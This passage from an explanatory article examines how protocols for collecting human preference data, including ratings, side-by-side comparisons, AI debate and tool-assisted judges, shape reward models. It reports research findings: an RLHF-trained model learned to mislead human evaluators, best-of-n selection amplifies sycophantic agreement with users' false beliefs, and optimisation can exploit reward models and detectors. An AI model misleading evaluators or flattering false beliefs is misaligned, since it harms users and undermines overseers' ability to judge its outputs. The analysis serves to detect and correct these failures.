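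Tools were less useful for mathematics. On 116 problems that GPT-4o got wrong, the longer prompt alone did better than any version with tools. Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple programming tasks that the judges could already handle. The researchers examined 30 pairs that the system got wrong. In nine, it picked the wrong tool, for example checking facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the judge made the same mistake with and without tools.

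People can check claims too, but doing it carefully is slow and expensive. Niwa and colleagues hired three professional annotators, who each examined up to ten web pages for every claim and recorded the passage that settled it. Each verdict took about three minutes and cost $2.50. With three verdicts per claim and an average of 11.3 claims per answer, that comes to about 100 minutes of annotator time and $85 per answer, or $170 for a pair. The annotators still couldn't settle 29% of the claims, nearly always because the pages they had didn't contain the information they needed.

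Checking only the claims that answer the question directly would cost about $21 per answer, assuming someone had already sorted them. A developer could instead check only the claims on which two answers disagree. If a pair contains two contradictions, settling both costs about $15 instead of $170. But this misses every error the answers share, so the developer should also check a random sample of the claims on which the answers agree.

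### Arguments for both answers

Annotators can also get help from AI systems that argue about the answers. A critique from one system is easy to get, but the annotator may be unable to tell whether it is right. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and each can point out weaknesses in the other's case.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether a claim was true before and after three rounds with either one or two GPT-4o advisers. They could ask questions, and the advisers cited sources. The single adviser argued for the right answer half the time.

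| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Each method had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes. Among sceptical participants, the difference in final accuracy between the methods (69.0% versus 64.3%) could have been due to chance.

One-sided advice failed because people often believed it when it was wrong. When a participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the participant kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Across all sessions with one adviser, final accuracy was about 84% when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people would trust a better adviser to the same extent, their accuracy with an adviser who is right a fraction q of the time would be:

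accuracy = 37% + 47% × q

This reaches 70% when q is about 0.7, so a single adviser who is right more than 70% of the time could do better than a debate. Debate is most useful when the developer doesn't know how much to trust the adviser, which is often the case when two answers contradict each other.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one adviser instead of a debate, who was again right half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

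The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even a debate that made everyone guess would have appeared to raise accuracy by nearly 9 points. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives the final figure of 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so that figure alone isn't clearly better than guessing.

Combining several people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate didn't help. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, so a developer can collect votes separately and skip the discussion. Developers can also use confidence to decide which labels to keep. Participants were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% when they rated their confidence at 85 or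 more out of 100. Keeping only those judgments would leave 27.6% of the data.

Debate had mixed results with model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A protocol that helps people may therefore not help a model judge.

In both studies, judges had to decide only which claim was true. An annotator making an overall judgment could follow the debate, identify the wrong answer and still prefer it for its style. Debate also requires a disagreement, so if neither answer mentions the bleeding risk, two systems that each defend one answer may have no reason to bring it up.

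### Combining ratings with comparisons

Ratings are cheap and show roughly how good an answer is, while comparisons separate answers of similar quality. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combined the two in a method for finding the best k items in a large pool, such as the best two of 40 answers. Their model gives each item i a hidden quality θᵢ, which determines both kinds of reply:

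P(thumbs-up for i) = Φ(β₀(θᵢ − θ₀))

P(i preferred to j) = Φ(β₁(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The threshold θ₀ is the quality at which a thumbs-up is as likely as a thumbs-down, and β₀ and β₁ measure how precise ratings and comparisons are. In the paper's main simulations, β₀ is 0.316, β₁ is 0.439 and θ₀ is 0. With these values, two items with qualities of 2 and 4 would get a thumbs-up 74% and 90% of the time. It would take a while to tell them apart from ratings, but a direct comparison would favour the better one 81% of the time.

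Every reply can change the estimates for several items. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A is probably better than D, although nobody compared them. A later thumbs-up for B also raises the estimate for A.

The method uses these estimates to choose the next question:

1. It estimates each item's quality, and how uncertain that estimate is, from all the replies so far.
2. It sets a cutoff c so that, on average, k items should lie above it.
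3. It adds up the expected cost of mistakes. For an item currently in the top k, this is how far its quality is expected to fall below the cutoff. For any other item, it is how far its quality is expected to rise above it.
4. It asks for the rating or comparison that should reduce this total most for its price.

In symbols, the total in step 3 is:

expected loss = Σ(top k) E[max(c − θᵢ, 0)] + Σ(others) E[max(θᵢ − c, 0)]

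The full version adjusts the cutoff to the quality of the items. With a fixed cutoff, the method would favour ratings because they reveal the pool's average quality, which doesn't help to pick the best items. Near the end of the budget, it can switch to asking whichever question is most likely to improve the selection immediately. In practice, it mostly asks for ratings at first, then for comparisons of items near the cutoff.

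Goldberger and Rudi tested the method in simulations with 10 to 160 items, assuming that ratings are right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. They measured the quality lost by choosing the wrong items. Ratings alone lost between 1.34 and 15.9 times as much as the combined method. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the combination. When the price rose to three times that of a rating, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both. Splitting the budget evenly between ratings and comparisons was sometimes nearly as good. The results depend on whether real annotators behave as the model assumes.

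Zhao and colleagues combined real judgments in their study of Chinese paintings. The experts gave 3,750 scores and made 45,900 comparisons, covering half of all possible pairs within each type of painting. The comparisons determined the order of the paintings. Paintings whose scores the experts agreed on served as anchors that tied this order to the scale from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × q + b)

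Here q is a painting's strength according to the comparisons, and a and b are the numbers that make the anchors' scores fit best. The researchers calculated the strengths in two ways, with Elo ratings (a system from chess) and with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of final scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. This agreement shows that the scores are stable, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because both methods used the same anchors.

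The comparisons produced more consistent rankings than the scores, even when the researchers used equal numbers of each. The study collected 12 times as many comparisons as scores, which would be expensive for a large set of AI answers.

Both methods treat ratings and comparisons as measurements of the same underlying quality. Goldberger and Rudi cite earlier research in which a model of this kind fitted human data well, as long as ratings and comparisons could differ in precision. But if annotators weight the qualities differently when they see a second answer, no single θ can describe both ratings and comparisons.

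In the invented weights from the ibuprofen pilot, good grammar added 0.8 points to an answer rated in isolation and the warning added 0.2, while side by side they added 0.7 and 0.9. An answer with the warning but poor grammar therefore scores 0.2 in isolation and 0.9 side by side, and one with good grammar but no warning scores 0.8 and 0.7. Ratings favour the second answer, while comparisons favour the first. A joint model would produce a compromise that depends on how many ratings and comparisons the developer bought, and more data of both kinds wouldn't resolve the conflict.

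Rating first and comparing later makes this worse. The answer with the warning would get poor ratings, so the method would rarely select it for the comparisons that could reveal its value. A developer can guard against this by also comparing a random share of low-rated answers. If answers with a particular quality, such as a drug warning, win more of those comparisons than their ratings predict, the developer should estimate one quality score from ratings and another from comparisons instead of merging them.

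## Choosing a protocol and checking the result

A pilot shows how much weight raters give each quality under each protocol, but not how much they should give it. If accuracy counts for three times as much in comparisons as in isolated ratings, the developer still has to decide which weight is closer to right, or whether both are too low.

### Why neither protocol sets the standard

*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) argues that judging options one at a time and judging them side by side are both unreliable. People who see one option may ignore something important because they can't evaluate it, and people who see two may give too much weight to a difference that will barely affect them. Sunstein therefore rejects the idea that comparison must be better because it offers more information. He says the right approach depends on the goal, such as increasing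 consumer welfare or preventing discrimination.

Each mode is also open to manipulation. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about the paper, quotes Sunstein's advice to an imaginary seller. When buyers see only one product, the seller should highlight a strong feature they can judge and describe a weak one in terms they can't. When buyers compare products, the seller should make it easy to compare them on a feature that sounds important, whether or not it matters. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because it reinforces whatever raters favor.

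Hiring experts reduces the problem but may not remove it. In one study that the post describes, inexperienced traders who each saw only one package would pay more for ten valuable baseball cards than for the same ten plus three cheaper ones. Experienced traders showed the same effect, but it was weaker.

Distinction bias is the best argument for judging answers in isolation. Users mostly read one answer at a time, so a difference that shows up only in a comparison may not matter to them.

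That argument fails for accuracy, because a wrong answer can harm a user who can't tell that it is wrong. Users' approval can also rise while their judgment gets worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after a model was trained on human feedback, people approved of its answers more often, but the answers weren't necessarily more correct. When people evaluated the model's answers to questions, their error rate rose from 42.9% before it was trained this way to 58.5% afterwards.

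### What counts as enough weight

A better standard is the answer that a person would choose on the user's behalf, knowing which claims are true and what could happen if the user relied on them. The judgments give a quality enough weight if they favour that answer.

Users' ratings of answers seen on their own are a reasonable guide to how much weight to give qualities that matter only during reading, such as warmth. The developer has to base the weights for accuracy and omissions on their consequences. For example, a pharmacist could say how much clumsy writing would be worth accepting to get a warning about bleeding.

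Suppose one answer is more accurate by d points, and the other is better on several other qualities by d₁, d₂ and so on. If those qualities have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the more accurate answer wins when:

weight of accuracy > (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / d

Whether accuracy has enough weight therefore depends on how much weight the other qualities have. A protocol can triple the weight of accuracy and still leave it too low if it also gives more weight to a confident tone.

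### From a list of qualities to a dataset

The developer can then choose a protocol in six steps:

1. Name the qualities that matter and give each an intended weight. Include distractor features, with a weight of zero.
2. Work out whether annotators can judge each quality alone, only beside another answer, or only with outside evidence.
3. Pick the cheapest protocol that makes every important quality visible.
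4. Run a pilot with edited answers and estimate the weights.
5. If a weight is wrong, find out why, change one part of the protocol and repeat the pilot with new prompts.
6. Collect the full dataset, with test items mixed in.

The names in step 1 need definitions because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. It helps to read some answers before fixing the list, since people often change their criteria once they see what they are judging. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for revising criteria in this way and tests it with 15 practitioners who were setting up model judges. They preferred scoring single answers when they wanted clarity and control, and comparing answers when the criteria were subjective. These preferences don't show which method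 gave the right weights.

Comparing answers in step 3 can take less effort than rating them. Goldberger and Rudi note that a thumbs-up can be easier to collect than a comparison, but a detailed rating may be harder. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. Scoring one document with an expert's rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points, took a median of 4.7 minutes, while comparing two documents took 1.9 minutes. The lawyers also favoured the document of higher intended quality more often when comparing (66.9% of cases) than when using rubrics (54.2%, with tied scores counted as half).

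The speed may have come partly from lawyers picking the longer document, which was the better one 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the worse documents that were longer than the better ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the two win rates give separate estimates for length and everything else:

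- length: (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points
- everything else: (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

About two thirds of the better document's original lead over chance was therefore associated with length. Some of that share may reflect real quality, since a longer legal analysis can cover more. Generating a new document may also change more than its length. But a developer who saw only the first result would have chosen comparisons without knowing how much they depended on length.

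Once annotators have read both answers, extra questions can add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the total was 455 seconds, or 9% more. Marked passages also show whether an annotator noticed an error.

### An illustrative example

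Suppose answer A leads by 3 points on accuracy, while answer B leads by 2 points on fluency and 1 on confident tone. A well-informed person would choose A. The weights below are invented and measured relative to fluency, which is set at 1.0.

| Situation | Weight of accuracy | Weight of fluency | Weight of tone | Points for A | Points for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated ratings | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | B wins by 1.3 |
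| Comparison raises only accuracy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | A wins by 0.5 |
| Comparison raises accuracy and tone | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | B wins by 0.3 |

With tone at 0.2, accuracy needs a weight above 2.2 / 3, or about 0.73, for A to win. With tone at 1.0, it needs a weight above 1.0. A weight of 0.9 is therefore enough only in the first comparison.

If one point in the table equals one unit of log-odds, the Bradley–Terry model converts the comparison margins into probabilities. An annotator chooses A with a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%, when only accuracy gains weight, and σ(−0.3), or 43%, when tone gains weight too. A majority vote of three annotators changes these figures to 68% and 39%. Adding annotators makes the result more consistent but doesn't correct the weights.

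The developer could fix the last case by giving annotators evidence that raises the weight of accuracy above 1.0, or by lowering the weight of tone below 0.7. If the two answers had the same tone, A would win by 0.7 and get 67% of the choices.

### How best-of-n selection magnifies a small error

A margin of 0.3 points can do harm under best-of-n selection, even though 43% of annotators still choose the right answer. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-reward answer out of n, so it doesn't preserve that split.

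Suppose the reward model learns the weights in the last row exactly, and the language model writes answers like A 90% of the time and answers like B 10% of the time. Every B scores 0.3 points above every A, so the system returns a B whenever at least one appears:

chance of returning B = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

Selection returns B 10% of the time with one answer, 34% with four, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. The size of B's lead doesn't matter, because selection uses only the order of the scores. If tone had a weight of 0.69, A would lead by 0.01 points and best-of-64 would almost never return B. With a weight of 0.71, it would return B 99.9% of the time, although the annotators' choices would differ by only half a percentage point between the two weights.

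Real answers differ in many other ways, so the change is less abrupt. If those differences give the scores a standard deviation of 1, a lead of 0.3 raises B's share from 10% to about 15% with 16 answers and about 18% with 64.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for how selection changes the share of answers with some trait:

change in share = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

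Here g is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher, and Cov is the covariance. Selection makes an answer n × Uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With 64 answers, this factor is about 34 for an answer that scores above 99% of the others, but only 0.08 for one that scores above 90%. Selection therefore spreads whatever traits are common among the very highest-scoring answers, even if the reward model is right about most ordinary answers.

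Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

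A reward model can do well on a test of ordinary answers and still favor a rare bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two each appear 49% of the time, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third is the worst and appears only 2% of the time, but it gets the highest reward. Across ordinary answers, reward still goes up with quality, yet best-of-64 selection would return the worst answer 73% of the time.

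One remedy is to correct the reward instead of the data. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. In the example above, subtracting 0.8 points for each point of confident tone would bring the weight of tone back to 0.2 and let A win. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect the penalized trait, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes.

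### Checking the judgments

The most direct check is to include pairs of answers where the developer knows which one is accurate. In half of these pairs, the accurate answer is also the more polished one, and in the other half, the inaccurate answer is more polished. Suppose annotators choose the accurate answer 90% of the time when it is more polished and 45% of the time when it is less polished. In log-odds, these rates are 2.2 and −0.2. Half their sum, 1.0, is the effect of accuracy, and half their difference, 1.2, is the effect of polish. The overall success rate of 67.5% doesn't show that polish had the larger effect.

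About 200 independent judgments of each kind give a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. The errors in the test should be as hard to spot as those in the real data, since obvious mistakes will make any protocol look good.

Experts can audit judgments on items that have no known answer. They need sources and enough time, and they shouldn't see the annotators' verdicts first. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a typical audit, in which a more experienced team annotated 210 randomly chosen items. The ordinary annotators averaged 91% accuracy against these labels. This shows that both teams applied the guidelines similarly, but it can't reveal an error that both missed or a flaw in the guidelines.

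Random audits can also miss rare dangerous errors. If experts find none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The developer should therefore also audit the answers with the highest rewards, since selection will favour those.

### Why agreement isn't enough

Many teams check their data by measuring how often annotators agree. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that agreement can be evidence that a measurement is reliable (it gives the same result when repeated) but not that it is valid (it measures the right thing). For example, annotators may agree because they all misread an instruction in the same way.

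The example with answers A and B shows how agreement can rise as the weights get worse. When comparison raises only the weight of accuracy, 62% of annotators choose A, and two random annotators agree 53% of the time. If the weight of tone then rose from 0.2 to 3.0, B would score 2.3 points higher than A, and 91% of annotators would choose it. Two random annotators would then agree 83% of the time, mostly on the wrong answer.

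Agreement can also improve for reasons unrelated to the weights. When experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues scored Chinese paintings, one gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81%. Someone who uses mostly 1s and 5s can't record finer differences, so side-by-side comparison may bring people's rankings closer together even if what they care about hasn't changed.

Consistency within one person has the same limit. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be highly consistent while measuring something the developer didn't intend. To detect this, the developer has to ask annotators how they understood the question.

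### Checking the trained model

The developer should also evaluate the trained model under a protocol that wasn't used in training, because a model can improve under its training protocol but not under another. If the training data came from comparisons, new annotators can rate single answers for the test. OpenAI didn't fully separate training from testing for its GPT-4o update, since it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both.

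An evaluation protocol that wasn't used in training can still miss the same errors as the training protocol. If annotators can't recognise a false claim whether they see answers alone or side by side, scores may rise under both protocols while accuracy falls. The evaluation therefore also needs questions with known answers.

Counting which kind of answer wins more pairs doesn't always predict what a reward model will learn, so the model needs its own test. Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices exactly, the kind of answer with the higher average log-odds of being chosen gets the higher average reward. Suppose annotators compare answers that agree with the user against answers that correct the user, and choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. Agreeing answers are favoured in nine of the ten pairs, but their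 average log-odds are about −0.1, so correcting answers get the higher average reward. The reward model can be tested directly by changing one quality of an answer at a time and comparing the scores.

Finally, the developer can run best-of-n selection with 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers and have experts check the accuracy of the winners for each number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a reward model lowers performance on the true objective, both with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning. If accuracy peaks at 16, the developer should use no more than 16 answers until the reward model is better.

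### Warning signs

Harvey and colleagues list five sources of problems in annotated data: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Problems that look alike in the data can need different remedies, so the table below gives a way to test for each likely cause.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer polished answers with known errors | They missed the errors, or cared more about style | Ask them to mark any errors |
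| Most isolated ratings are tied, but comparisons have clear winners | The scale is too coarse, or annotators lack a standard | Try side-by-side ratings on the same scale |
| Annotators rarely call a tie between equally good answers | The comparison exaggerates small differences | Include identical answers and answers that differ only in tone |
| The preferred answer changes when the other one becomes longer | Length has too much weight | Add padding without changing the content |
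| Agreement rises, but accuracy on known items doesn't | Annotators share a shortcut or a misreading | Ask them to explain a sample of choices |
| People often reverse their own verdicts | The answers are too close, or the annotators have no real preference | Repeat pairs with a large, known difference |
| One group of annotators consistently disagrees with another | They read the criterion differently or hold different values | Define the criterion more precisely and see whether the gap closes |
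| The trained model improves only under its training protocol | It has learned something that only that protocol rewards | Check answers against known facts |
| Reward rises with n while expert ratings fall | The reward model gives some trait the wrong weight | Compare the traits of winning and ordinary answers |

For the first sign, the remedy depends on whether annotators mark the error. If they can't find it, they need outside evidence. If they mark it and still choose the answer that contains it, the developer should set a rule for how much accuracy counts.
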